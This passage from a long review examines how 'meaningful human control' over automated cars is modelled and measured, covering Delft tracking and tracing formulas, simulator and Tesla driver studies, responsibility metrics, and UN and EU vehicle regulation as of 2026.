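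The choice of rule matters more for how someone would use the score than for what the simulated car does. The decision rule already multiplies safety by tracing, so a car with zero tracing would never overtake. Within an encounter, the software maximises tracking alone, because tracing stays constant until the encounter ends. The sum becomes a problem when someone uses it to compare two cars or approve one.

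The sum inside tracking is harder to defend. It gives the same value to a perfectly safe car that fails completely on travel time and a quick car that is completely unsafe. When Suryana asked the interviewed experts to rank the people involved in a similar case, most put the cyclist first and nobody put the cyclist last. The passengers never came first and most often came last. The sum differs greatly from that ranking because it weights the cyclist's safety and the passenger's time equally.

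### The authors' defence

Calvert and Mecacci anticipated much of this. They call the case an arbitrary demonstration of their approach and the parameter values "arbitrary, but nevertheless logical". They started from assumptions and adjusted them until the model was stable. They warn readers not to over-analyse the absolute values and invite other researchers to replace the formulas with better-founded ones. They didn't compare the model with any existing controller because they thought such a comparison would be invalid.

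This is a good answer to complaints about particular numbers, such as the objection that d1 is 0.4 and not 0.5. The model also shows that software can represent two human aims as separate quantities and adjust a manoeuvre to serve both.

It is a weaker answer to the problem with tracing. A demonstration of meaningful human control has to include that control, even if only in simplified form, and these equations don't represent anyone's understanding. Calvert and Mecacci also claim in their abstract that the case "shows the validity of the developed approach". A simulation with arbitrary parameters, no benchmark and a score that rises largely by construction can't show that. A simple controller that always waited for a gap of, say, one metre might have had fewer bad experiences, and including one for comparison would have helped the reader judge what the reasons added.

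The formula has a maximum of about 3, which is also in some tension with their general view that control comes in degrees and that nobody can establish a theoretical maximum, because people's values conflict. They would presumably reply that 3 is only the top of this model's scale, which is fair as long as nobody reads 2.7 as "90% under human control".

### A minimum for each person

Suryana describes earlier formal models, including this one, as hypothetical and dependent on strong assumptions about how reasons relate to decisions. Calvert co-authored two later models from Delft that were meant to improve on these. Both keep the cyclist, add the policymaker, and connect each person's reasons to quantities such as distance and waiting time.

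In the supervision framework by Suryana and colleagues, each person's score stays at 1 until the car crosses a threshold and then falls exponentially:

- The driver's score is e^(−0.2 · (t − 10)) once the car has spent more than t = 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist.
- The cyclist's score is a safety value multiplied by a comfort value. Safety depends on a distance of 8 metres, and comfort starts to fall after 5 seconds of closer following.
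- The policymaker's score is e^(−0.2 · d), where d is how many metres the car is over the centre line.

The minimum that triggers a new path is 0.7 for everyone:

min(R_driver, R_cyclist, R_policymaker) < 0.7

This fixes the problem of compensation between reasons, since a satisfied driver can't make up for a frightened cyclist. In the simulation, a car without the framework stayed behind the cyclist and reached its goal after 35 seconds. With the framework, the driver's score triggered a new plan at 11.5 seconds, and the car overtook and arrived after 18. (The formula puts the trigger at about 11.8 seconds, which is close enough.)

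(The cyclist's safety formula has a sign error as printed, which makes the score rise above 1 when the car gets too close. The next paper has the sign the right way round.)

However, the minimum only triggers a search for another path. The new path may not keep everyone's score above 0.7, and some scores did fall temporarily during the overtaking manoeuvre. Suryana and colleagues leave the choice between alternative paths to future work. A low score can also temporarily reduce their planner's penalty for entering areas that traffic rules prohibit. The framework is therefore likely to resolve a conflict to the policymaker's disadvantage, whoever's score triggered it.

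The results also depend on the shape of the curves. A car that is 1.5 metres over the centre line still scores 0.74 on the policymaker's curve, which is above the threshold. It would have to be almost 1.8 metres over before the violation itself prompted a new plan. Anyone who thinks a solid line should never be crossed would reject this curve, because for them the score should drop to 0 at the line.

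### Weights for each person

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, take up the question of which path to choose. They cite the sum of reasons in the 2020 model as their inspiration and add weights to it. For the cyclist case, in which each person has one reason, the score of a path is

S = B · (w1·F1 + w2·F2 + w3·F3)

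F1, F2 and F3 are the average scores of the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist along the path. The weights w1, w2 and w3 add up to 1. The balance factor B is 1 if the weights are equal, shrinks as they become more unequal, and is 0 if anyone's weight is 0:

B = (1 − deviation from equal weights) · min(w_i / w_i*)

Here w_i* is the ideal weight, normally one third for each person. The deviation is the root mean square difference between the actual and ideal weights, divided by the length of the vector of ideal weights. (For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the paper gives B as 0.487, but the formula gives about 0.404.)

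The model scored four paths for a car behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h, on a road with 3.5-metre lanes and no oncoming traffic. The car could overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. With equal weights, overtaking with the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. More weight on the cyclist favoured the large gap, and more weight on the policymaker favoured staying behind. Small changes in the weights could switch the result abruptly.

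The balance factor doesn't supply the missing minimum, because it applies to the weights and not to the scores. It penalises an assessor who ignores the cyclist when setting the weights. With equal weights it imposes no penalty, so a path that scores 1 with the driver and the policymaker but 0 with the cyclist still gets 0.67.

B can't change which path ranks first either. It depends only on the weights, so for any given set of weights it multiplies all four scores by the same number. The ranking stays the same unless B is 0, when all the paths tie. Suryana and colleagues say that B discourages leaving anyone out, and it does lower the scores of lopsided weightings. But someone who has already chosen such weights will get the same path with or without B.

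The result for equal weights is a reason to be careful about summing scores, because the path that leaves the cyclist the least room comes first, although the experts in the interview study put the cyclist's safety above everything else. Suryana and colleagues say that the framework exposes such tensions and is not an endorsement of breaking traffic rules. They also list equal weighting as a limitation and leave open how to choose better weights. A simple improvement would be to combine the two models by first discarding every path on which anyone's score falls below a minimum and then using the weights to choose among the rest. If no path is left, the car would have to slow down and leave more room, or hand the decision to a person.

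### Testing for a response

These formulas all measure how satisfied people would be with a manoeuvre, but tracking requires the car's behaviour to change when their reasons change.

*CARE-Drive*, the test of vision-language models on the same overtaking problem, comes closer to the definition. It varies the reasons and also features of the situation, such as the time to a collision with oncoming traffic, whether there are vehicles behind and how long the car has been waiting. The same procedure would work for the 2020 model. A researcher could double the weight of the safety reason and check whether the car leaves more room, which would be a better test of tracking than the rising control score.

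None of the later models has a term for tracing. This avoids adding tracing to tracking but leaves out half of the theory. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) warns against basing responsibility on tracking alone. A car could respond perfectly to the driver, the cyclist and the policymaker while nobody at the manufacturer understood why, or accepted responsibility if it stopped doing so. A formula for tracing would need data on what particular people know and accept, which a simulation of a car and a cyclist can't provide.

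## Measuring control with real drivers

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compares how 24 people drove in a simulator with how much control they felt they had. The simulated car would steer into a motorcyclist unless they intervened.

### The simulator study

The participants were 23 to 36 years old and came from the student and research community at Delft. Each wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel with force feedback. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-lane rural road, and the participants had no pedals. The traffic ahead travelled at 40 km/h, so they repeatedly had to overtake by moving into the opposite lane between oncoming vehicles. Each run covered about 1.4 km and took less than two minutes.

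George and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the steering between the driver and the automation. In haptic shared control, both turn the wheel at the same time, and the driver feels the automation's steering as a force. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time. The automation stops steering when the driver applies more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, a very light pull, and gradually resumes once the driver has eased off for more than a second. After one manual run, each participant did four runs in each mode.

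In all eight automated runs, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, like a level 2 system that has failed to detect one. Participants knew the system might make such mistakes and that they had to intervene. After two or three runs they presumably expected a failure, so the study shows little about how drivers supervise a car that works well for months.

After each automated run, the participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five were based on properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived from tracking and tracing, such as people having enough ability and authority to control the outcome. The other two concerned safety and trust. The simulator recorded measures such as reaction time and steering conflict, which is how hard the driver and the automation pulled against each other.

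George and colleagues predicted 15 links between these measures and the ratings. In the table, the slope shows how a rating changes as the measure rises, and p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no link.

| Driver's rating | Measures expected to match it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | Reaction time, maximum steering force, steering reversals, jerkiness, time to collision | Slower reactions went with higher ratings, the opposite of the prediction (slope 0.24, p = 0.014) |
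| The car understood my intentions | Steering conflict, takeovers | More conflict went with lower ratings, as predicted (slope −0.34, p = 0.001) |
| I understood the car | Steering conflict, steering reversals | No link found |
| We were working together | Steering conflict, maximum steering force, steering reversals, takeovers | No link found |
| I felt responsible | Takeovers, deviation from the automation's path | No link found |

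Only one of the 15 predictions held up. With 15 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one false positive would be unsurprising. The conflict result remains significant after a standard correction for multiple tests, but the reaction-time result does not. The other 13 results don't rule out weak links, because 24 people are too few to detect them.

To explain the reaction-time result, George and colleagues considered whether people who felt in control became complacent and reacted late. They doubted this because drivers using shared control both reacted faster and rated their control higher. That isn't a strong objection, since their statistical model already accounts for the mode, so the slope reflects differences between runs in the same mode. They also suggested that a driver who reacts late has to make a larger correction and may feel more in charge as a result, in which case a high control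 rating could be a sign of a near miss.

Shared control did better on four of the eight measures that George and colleagues expected to differ between the modes. In traded control, drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations later, their maximum steering force was 0.57 higher, and the shortest time to collision was 0.35 lower. Drivers also took over more often in shared control, by 1.37 standard deviations, but this partly reflects how the researchers defined a takeover. In traded control, it meant that the driver's pull had switched the automation off, while in shared control it meant any moment when the driver and the automation began to pull against each other, which can happen much more often. The reaction times also relied on different signals in the two modes. Time to collision doesn't have this problem, so it is the best evidence that shared control helped, although it is the smallest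 of the four effects.

In written comments, participants said they disliked steering forces that worked against their intentions, and some found it hard to readjust after abrupt takeovers. One said they felt less responsible when shared control forced them into certain moves. Two researchers sorted the comments into 57 factors and agreed on 38 before discussing the rest. This is only moderate agreement, and sorting comments is a simpler task than scoring a whole car for human control.

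### What Tesla drivers said

Accounts from people who use partial automation on real roads avoid some of these limits. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analysed 99 interviews with users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, an early-access system that drivers had to supervise at all times. They searched the transcripts for passages that mentioned a driving task, such as braking, near a word such as "safe" or "trust". They counted the car as tracking the driver's reasons if they judged that it had done what the driver wanted. The table adds up their results for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and staying in lane.

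| What the driver felt | Driver's reasons tracked | Driver's reasons not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

All 37 passages about feeling unsafe described a car that hadn't tracked the driver's reasons, but 13 of the 54 passages about feeling safe did too. One driver felt safe because of his own operational control, as he kept a foot near the accelerator and could override sudden braking. Another felt safe because of trust in the software, and considered the car the better driver even though it signalled differently from a human. Neither feeling shows that the car was responding to the driver's reasons.

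In the rest of the table, the driver's feeling and the car's behaviour match partly because Suryana and colleagues took both from the same passage. A driver who felt unsafe would naturally go on to describe something the car did wrong. The researchers recommend comparing such accounts with data from the cars.

In the Delft thesis, Suryana uses the same 99 interviews to assess four safety features. A feature had to work as Tesla described, and the driver had to feel safe with it or trust it. More than 80% of the mentions of lane departure avoidance and blind spot monitoring met both criteria. Automatic emergency braking and collision warnings had mixed results. Drivers credited them with preventing crashes, but also reported braking for no visible reason and a failure to respond to debris on a highway.

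This assessment uses perceived safety and trust as proxies for whether the car met the driver's expectations. The 2024 results are an argument against this, because in a quarter of the passages about feeling safe, the car had not done what the driver wanted.

For tracing, Suryana counted what drivers reported about their own role. Thirty-nine said they drove with both hands on the wheel and 13 with one hand, although Tesla's instructions require hands on the wheel at all times. Nineteen explicitly accepted that they had to stay in control and remain responsible. The others may not have mentioned it, so these counts aren't percentages of drivers. One driver who knew he was supposed to stay alert said he no longer paid full attention on familiar roads, because he had "gotten comfortable with it over time".

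Several drivers were more attentive with Full Self-Driving Beta than with the older Autopilot. According to one of the propositions that accompany the thesis, operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is true, each improvement in the automation of level 2 cars would make it harder to keep the driver involved. The interviews provide some support for the idea, but they can't establish that a sense of hazard is the only way to keep drivers feeling responsible.

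The drivers were also an unusual group. The researchers recruited them mostly through online communities of Tesla enthusiasts, and Tesla had selected beta users partly by their safety scores. Ordinary owners may well be less careful or less forgiving of mistakes.

### What experts expect and what they prefer

The thesis also examines whether an automated decision would match people's reasons before anyone builds it into a car. In the case of the cyclist and the solid double yellow lines, the 18 experts first predicted what everyone on the road would do. Some also explained what the car should do, and their answers often differed from the predictions.

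Experts who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited traffic rules and safety. But only one expert said the car should stay there, and that expert was the only participant with a background in the legal side of automated vehicles. Others thought it should overtake, citing reasons such as steadier traffic and less stress for a cyclist with a car close behind. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* describes one expert who thought human drivers would find it "stupid" to wait beside an empty lane. If the driver takes over and passes, as five of the experts expected, the car's decision has little effect.

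In Suryana's ranking task, 12 of 17 experts put the cyclist first and the other five put the road policymakers first. The questionnaire made the passenger's low ranking likely, because the cyclist wanted a safe distance while the passenger wanted to reach the office on time. A passenger on the way to a hospital might have ranked higher. (The remaining expert refused to rank the three because legal and safety obligations should decide the matter.)

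These answers give a standard for judging a car's decision, but they don't measure any car or driver. They also show that a car can obey the rule exactly and still do something that most of the experts who expressed a preference didn't want.

### Douer and Meyer's measure of responsibility

The component approach starts by identifying the people and parts behind a decision. Two engineers at Tel Aviv University start instead from statistics about what the human and the automation do. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human's share of causal responsibility as

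Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action the whole system takes, and Y is everything the automation has detected, concluded and selected. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits; a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the action once Y is known. The human's share is 0 if no uncertainty remains, because the automation then fully determines the action, and 1 if knowing Y doesn't help predict the action at all.

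Suppose a warning system advises braking in half of all situations, and the driver always makes the final decision. The driver goes against the advice one time in ten, whether the advice is to brake or not. The driver therefore brakes half the time, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains once the advice is known is −0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the driver's share is 0.47. The table gives the share for other drivers with the same system.

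| What the driver does | Driver's share |
|---|---|
| Always follows the advice | 0 |
| Goes against it one time in ten | 0.47 |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 |

The last two rows show that the measure captures independence from the automation, whatever the reason for it. The driver who tosses a coin is assigned full responsibility without responding to anything on the road, so the measure doesn't capture tracking. An attentive driver who would have braked for the same pedestrians without the advice gets a low share, because the advice predicts the driver's actions well.

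The measure captures one precondition for tracing. Douer and Meyer assume that meaningful human control requires the human to have some causal responsibility for the outcome. They applied their model to an autonomous weapon whose operator can always overrule it. Once the automation was more than twice as good as the operator at distinguishing targets, the operator's share of causal responsibility fell below 20%, and when it was more than three times as good, the share was close to zero. These figures assume a rational operator who values outcomes the same way as the designers. They are a good argument against treating the power to overrule a machine as proof of control. But the model doesn't measure whether the operator understands or accepts responsibility, and it counts the engineers' choices as part of the automation. It also leaves out time, which is a serious limitation for driving,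 where a takeover can depend on two or three seconds.

The measure can describe both what people do and what a rational person would do. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which participants classified items with help from automated systems of varying quality. The predicted share of responsibility correlated strongly with both the share participants took on and the share they felt they had. The exception was participants who were poor at the task and had a much better system, because they relied on it too little and took on more responsibility than was optimal.

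These shares are all averages over many decisions, but a crash is a single event. Douer and Meyer (2023) therefore developed three retrospective measures in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. One is an average over past events, and the other two apply to a single interaction, which is closer to what a crash investigator needs.

### How much room one road user leaves another

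The other measure, from Delft, concerns interactions between road users. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, argue that a road user who takes away another's safe options bears some causal responsibility for what happens to them. The measure compares the options that remain with those in a baseline case:

reduction = (n_norm − n_actual) / n_norm

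Here n_actual is the number of moves that the second road user can make without a collision, given what the first one did. The baseline, n_norm, is the number they would have had if the first road user had followed a prescribed norm. The score runs from −1 to 1. (The full formula adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

In the paper's simplest example, two cars are in a single lane on a grid, with one empty cell between them, and the norm is to stay put. If the car behind stays put, the car in front has six feasible moves. If the car behind moves into the gap, the car in front can no longer back up and has five, so the score is (6 − 5) / 6, or 0.17. If the car in front backs into the gap instead, the car behind goes from four moves to three, and the score is 0.25. Each action removes one move, but the second score is higher because the car behind had fewer moves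 to start with. If the car in front moves forward, the car behind gains a move and the score is −0.25, which George and colleagues call courteous.

The score depends on whoever sets the norm, such as a road authority, as well as on the drivers. If the norm is to keep moving forward one cell at a time, the car behind complies with that norm when it moves into the gap, so its score drops from 0.17 to 0, even though both cars are in the same places as before.

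This gives the measure a limited connection to tracking. If the norm expresses a policymaker's reason, a positive score shows that a car departed from it to someone else's disadvantage. But a car could score 0 by chance, and the measure doesn't test whether the car's behaviour would change if the reason changed. For tracing, the measure can identify which vehicle restricted another, but not which engineer or driver understood that this would happen. It also assumes everyone has perfect information. A cyclist who hasn't noticed a car behind may have several safe moves but not know which they are.

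*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) adapts the measure from grids to continuous movement, which real traffic requires. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends it to groups. The original formula needs this extension because two cars can each block the same escape route for a third road user. Changing either car's move alone would not open the route, so both cars would score 0, even though together they left the third road user with nowhere to go.

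### Is feeling in control evidence of control?

In laboratory experiments by Douer and Meyer, people's sense of their own contribution matched their measured contribution fairly well, which gives some reason to take drivers' feelings seriously. However, the participants made the same kind of decision repeatedly. A driver supervising a car has far fewer chances to learn what would have happened without them.

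In the simulator study, participants rated the car higher for understanding their intentions when it pulled against them less. But the automation followed a prerecorded path with fixed settings and couldn't understand anyone's intentions. George and colleagues acknowledge this and note that careful tuning may be enough to make drivers feel understood. A manufacturer could therefore raise this rating by making the steering feel softer, without making the car respond to any additional reasons.

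They also state that perceived control doesn't show that a system meets the conditions. The reaction-time result supports this, as do the Tesla drivers who felt safe when the car did something unwanted. A feeling of control seems to be, at best, weak evidence of tracking.

Asking drivers whether they feel responsible is a reasonable way to assess part of tracing, because that part is a state of mind. Someone who sincerely accepts responsibility for what the car does has met it. In the simulator, responsibility ratings were fairly high in both modes. The researchers had told participants in advance that they needed to intervene, which was apparently enough to make them feel responsible. But people can also accept responsibility for crashes they had no realistic chance of preventing. High ratings therefore need to be combined with evidence of ability, because on their own they may only show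 that drivers are willing to take the blame.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether drivers' ratings of how much they feel in control measure control. Researchers could vary how strongly the steering wheel affects the simulated car, without telling participants, and check whether the ratings change. If participants report feeling just as much in control when the wheel has half its usual effect, the ratings measure something else, such as comfort.

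### Which parts of the system the studies cover

The studies with people are very unevenly spread across the road automation system.

| Part of the system | Simulator study | Tesla interviews | Expert interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Ratings, reactions and steering | Drivers' own accounts | Experts' predictions |
| Vehicle | Steering forces and path | Drivers' accounts of its behaviour | Imagined car |
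| Infrastructure | One fixed road | Occasional remarks, such as on confusing turn lanes | Solid lines in an imagined case |
| Environment | Traffic in varied positions | Occasional remarks, such as on sunlight blinding a camera | Empty opposite lane |
| Designers | Not assessed | Tesla's published descriptions | Not assessed |
| Road authorities | Not assessed | Not assessed | Experts' ranking of policymakers' intentions |
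| Remote operators | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

The driver is the only person whose control these studies measured directly, and only the simulator study recorded behaviour. The studies mostly treated the infrastructure and the environment as background. None varied the lane markings or the weather to test whether drivers still understood what the car would do.

George and colleagues list their focus on drivers as a limitation and suggest that others could use their method to assess remote operators. Much of it would transfer to an operator who steers a car over a wireless link, and researchers could add a delay to the connection. The method would suit designers less well, because reaction times and steering forces are irrelevant to someone who made the key decision two years earlier. A better test for designers would be to show them recordings of difficult situations,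 stop each one early, and ask what their car will do next. Comparing their answers with what the car did would measure their understanding much more directly than a company's disclaimer does. Researchers could give road authorities a similar test by showing them photographs of worn lane markings and asking which ones a car's camera would fail to follow.

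## Use in vehicle design and approval

Designers and authorities barely appear in the studies with drivers, although they make many of the decisions that could prevent a crash. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023) developed a framework for these two groups in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*. They thought earlier work had been slow to reach practice because its principles were so abstract.

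### Layers for the vehicle and the road

The framework starts from the proximity scale of human reasons. Calvert, Johnsen and George add a layer for the vehicle and another for the infrastructure. These layers show where people have built their reasons into cars and roads, since cars and roads have none of their own.

| Layer | Distal reasons | Proximal reasons | Distal components | Proximal components |
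|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Values and norms | Intentions to brake or steer | Policymakers, designers | Driver |
| Vehicle | Operational design domain, vehicle legislation | What the control system optimises, and within what limits | Driving automation, messages from outside the car | Driver assistance systems |
| Infrastructure | Road design and condition, guidelines on support for automated driving | What digital road systems optimise, and within what limits | Traffic management centres, radio messages to cars | Traffic signals, markings, signs |

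Tracing depends on the people in the human layer, who can influence the other two layers. For example, a policymaker can shape a law, and a driver can take the wheel. Tracking requires the components in all three layers to follow human reasons as closely as possible.

The table includes road markings and signs, which the 2020 component list left out, but it has no layer for the environment. Some of the positions are also odd. Driving automation counts as distal because engineers program it in advance, while driver assistance counts as proximal, even though both move the car directly. Calvert and colleagues admit that the positions are debatable and say that little depends on them. That is fair if the table serves as a checklist, but the debatable positions would be a problem for anyone who wanted to rank components by how much control they give people.

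In 2018 there were 64 fully automated metros in 42 cities, and Calvert and colleagues know of no major accident caused primarily by a failure of the automation. They attribute this record to separate tracks, double doors between platform and train, and staff in control rooms. Metro passengers are safe without anyone in a driver's seat largely because engineers simplified the environment. Cities can't simplify most streets this way, but they can choose which streets driverless cars may use.

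### Two kinds of updating

A second diagram shows how the system changes. It centres on a car that the automation or a driver can control. Good and bad experiences on the road feed back to designers and to society, and either may respond by changing the car or the law.

The diagram includes a rule for designers:

reasons of the automation → human reasons + b

Here b is a safety buffer, such as extra time for a takeover or a request for the driver to confirm a manoeuvre. The rule can't be calculated like an equation, because seconds and confirmation requests can't be added to reasons, but the idea behind it is still useful. Calvert and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds to take over. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 56 metres in 2 seconds and 720 metres in 26, so a design that suits the average driver would leave the slowest ones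 far too little time.

When a driver almost hits a braking car and keeps a larger distance afterwards, that change is an implicit proximal update. Explicit distal updates include driver training and new software for cars. Calvert and colleagues mention two other combinations but set them aside because designers can't rely on them. One is a driver switching on a speed limiter, and the other is a road change that improves control although the road authority made it for another reason.

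They present both kinds of updating as ways to increase human control, but either can also reduce it. The Tesla driver learned from experience to stop paying full attention on familiar roads, and one of their own practical cases begins with a software change that made things worse.

### Video games in a moving car

Tesla originally blocked the games on its central screen while the car was moving. At the end of 2020, it changed the software to allow play during trips. Tesla said the games were only for passengers, but nothing stopped a driver from playing while supervising the automation, and some did. In late 2021, after press coverage, NHTSA opened an investigation covering more than half a million Teslas. Within about a week, Tesla released an update that locked the games whenever the car was in motion.

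Calvert and colleagues begin their analysis by choosing tracing as the relevant condition, because a supervising driver has to understand the system's limits and be able to act as a reliable backup.

In the diagram, the feedback about Tesla went from drivers to the media, then to NHTSA, and finally to the company. Mercedes-Benz had a similar problem the same year, when it discovered that some of its cars could show television and web pages during driving. It reported itself to NHTSA and recalled the cars, so the feedback went straight to the designers. Both companies eventually made an explicit distal update.

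Supervision is still monotonous after the updates, so drivers may find other distractions. Calvert and colleagues list possible measures, including better warnings, augmented reality, awareness campaigns and extra training. They know of no crash caused by the games, and suggest that a driver who had a near miss while playing may have learned from it.

This account clearly describes how the companies found out and responded, but it starts too late. Tesla's change in 2020 was also an explicit distal update, and a review before its release would have been more valuable than any later analysis. After adding the screen, which is missing from the 2020 component list, a reviewer could have used the list to ask what a game does to the driver's state, which sensor would detect a driver who was playing, and who at Tesla had approved the change. Calvert and colleagues don't ask who approved it. They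 apply the tracing condition only to the driver, even though the framework is meant for designers.

The other two cases concern driver training and cars that learn by themselves. The training case draws on a 2020 experiment by Shaw and colleagues. Drivers given only an operating manual took almost ten times as long as drivers with specific training to give driving their full attention when necessary. One experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts, but a difference that large is a good reason for authorities to consider the driver's training when they approve a car.

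### A workshop on regulation

The Delft study closest to the subject of vehicle rules is a short paper by Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*. It reports on a workshop with 11 invited experts from universities, applied research institutes, industry and government. After a talk on meaningful human control, the participants discussed in small groups where it was lacking. The organisers took notes and summarised them. (The paper dates the workshop to June 2025, four months after its own publication, so 2024 is more likely.)

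Calvert and Zgonnikov sort the participants' complaints by condition. Under tracing, they put complaints about drivers who can't take back control in time, don't know what their car can do, or are mistaken about which mode it is in. Under tracking, they put those about the vehicle's behaviour, its fallback and the possibility of remote intervention. The paper doesn't examine any individual regulation, so it can't show which parts of tracking or tracing a given rule covers.

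Authorities have traditionally divided the work between one test for the vehicle as a machine and another for the driver's behaviour. But an automated car has driving behaviour of its own, and how well a person can supervise it depends on the particular car. Calvert and Zgonnikov therefore conclude that it is no longer feasible to certify drivers and vehicles independently. The participants proposed assessing drivers throughout their driving lives and recertifying cars as their software changes.

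The participants also agreed that meaningful human control is essential to solving these problems. Their agreement is weak evidence, since the workshop opened with a talk on why such control matters. The paper describes level 3 as automation that a vigilant human supervises, but under the SAE standard the person may stop watching the road until the car issues a request to take over. The paper's criticism of supervision therefore applies better to level 2.

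### The rules in December 2026

Two of the main sets of rules are in force, and a third is awaiting final adoption. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the world forum on vehicle regulations. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) has applied since September 2024 and covers driver control assistance systems, which are roughly level 2. The driver remains responsible, and the car must check that the driver is still engaged. Governments have kept revising the rules, and the European Commission (2025) listed Regulation 171 among those up for amendment in November 2025.

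The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), whose current version dates from March 2026, covers cars that need no driver. Its opening paragraphs state that these cars should not be required to have systems for monitoring the driver's availability. They also leave out a common data format for platoons of vehicles from different makers, because standardisation was still under way. The regulation therefore does little to address the platooning problems the Delft group described.

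The new UN rules on automated driving systems cover level 3 and above. They consist of UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation 26, a template that countries such as the United States and China can adapt. The UN forum adopted both texts in June 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July, and it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) forecast in May that the EU would incorporate the regulation into its approval rules shortly after the vote. China has a national regulation based on the global draft, with more detailed provisions, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

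Under the new rules, a manufacturer must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the automation is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system covering the automation's whole life cycle (UN News, 2026). Once the cars are on sale, it must monitor them, report safety-relevant events and use what it learns, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The cars must record data on how the automation performs.

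The table sorts five kinds of requirements by Delft subsystem. The example for remote operation comes from Firlej and Taeihagh, who in 2020 classified rules on automated vehicles by the type of human control they require.

| Requirement | Example | Subsystem it tests | Who is answerable | Closest part of tracking or tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | UN Regulation 171 | Driver, through a vehicle component | Driver for supervising, manufacturer for the monitoring system | Tracing: capacity |
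| Operational design domain | UN Regulation 185 | Vehicle, under stated conditions of infrastructure and environment | Manufacturer | Tracking: safety and traffic rules |
| Remote operation | Licensed operators, two-way communication links | Remote operator, who has no place in the four subsystems, and the vehicle's connection | Operating company and remote operator | Tracing: capacity |
| Safety management | UN Regulation 185 | None of the four; it tests the manufacturer's organisation | Manufacturer | Tracing: knowledge |
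| Data recording | UN Regulation 185 | Vehicle | Manufacturer | Neither directly, but it supplies evidence for both |

Regulation 185 also covers driver monitoring to some extent. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a correction to a paragraph on whether a person is looking at the area relevant to driving. Such monitoring makes sense for level 3, where a person may have to take over.

None of these requirements makes a highway authority responsible for the road, which matters only as a condition under which the car must work. If a car is approved for roads with clear markings and the markings then wear away, the manufacturer must ensure that the car copes or stops, but the rules in the table don't oblige anyone to repaint them. National road law may require repainting, but whoever approves the car doesn't check that law.

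In most rows the answerable party is a company, but the tracing condition requires a person. A manufacturer can be fully liable in law even if nobody who works there meets that condition. The safety management audit is the requirement most likely to reveal that nobody does. It would also have been relevant to Uber's ineffective safety culture.

The new rules can also be designed to reduce operational control. Inside Global Tech apparently counts disabling the manual controls while the automation is on as a safeguard against misuse. Reducing operational control is compatible with meaningful human control if the system still meets the tracking and tracing conditions. Inside Global Tech also describes UN Regulation 157 as a rule on driver assistance, but that regulation covers a level 3 lane-keeping system.

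### No sign of adoption

No authority or manufacturer appears to have used the Delft taxonomy or the evaluation cascade to design or approve a car. Calvert and colleagues asked in 2023 whether manufacturers and regulators follow meaningful human control, and answered "not explicitly and certainly not exclusively". The workshop participants saw no clear legal guidance on how to assess such control.

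Several organisations that could have adopted the method took part in the Delft project. *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, a notice from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, lists the vehicle authority RDW, the driver licensing body CBR, Toyota and DAF Trucks among the participants. They presumably know the ideas, but their participation doesn't show that they used the results. Companies rarely publish their internal design reviews, so one of them may have tried the component list without reporting it.

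Calvert and colleagues want governments to require checks on meaningful human control and an enforceable action plan from each manufacturer. Using the cascade for this seems premature while its reliability is untested, because a manufacturer that lost an approval over a score of 2 for moral awareness would have good grounds to appeal.

### The case for testing outcomes

The new UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass/fail tests. Their central benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, and the automation must be at least as safe. Proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls this driver a "technology-neutral comparator". Manufacturers should explain how they apply it, and no approach is preferred.

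Regulators give practical reasons for this approach. UNECE told UN News that common rules prevent fragmented national approaches and let manufacturers expand across markets. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supported performance requirements over prescriptive ones. A fixed test would also become outdated as software changes, while a company with good procedures should catch problems that no test covers.

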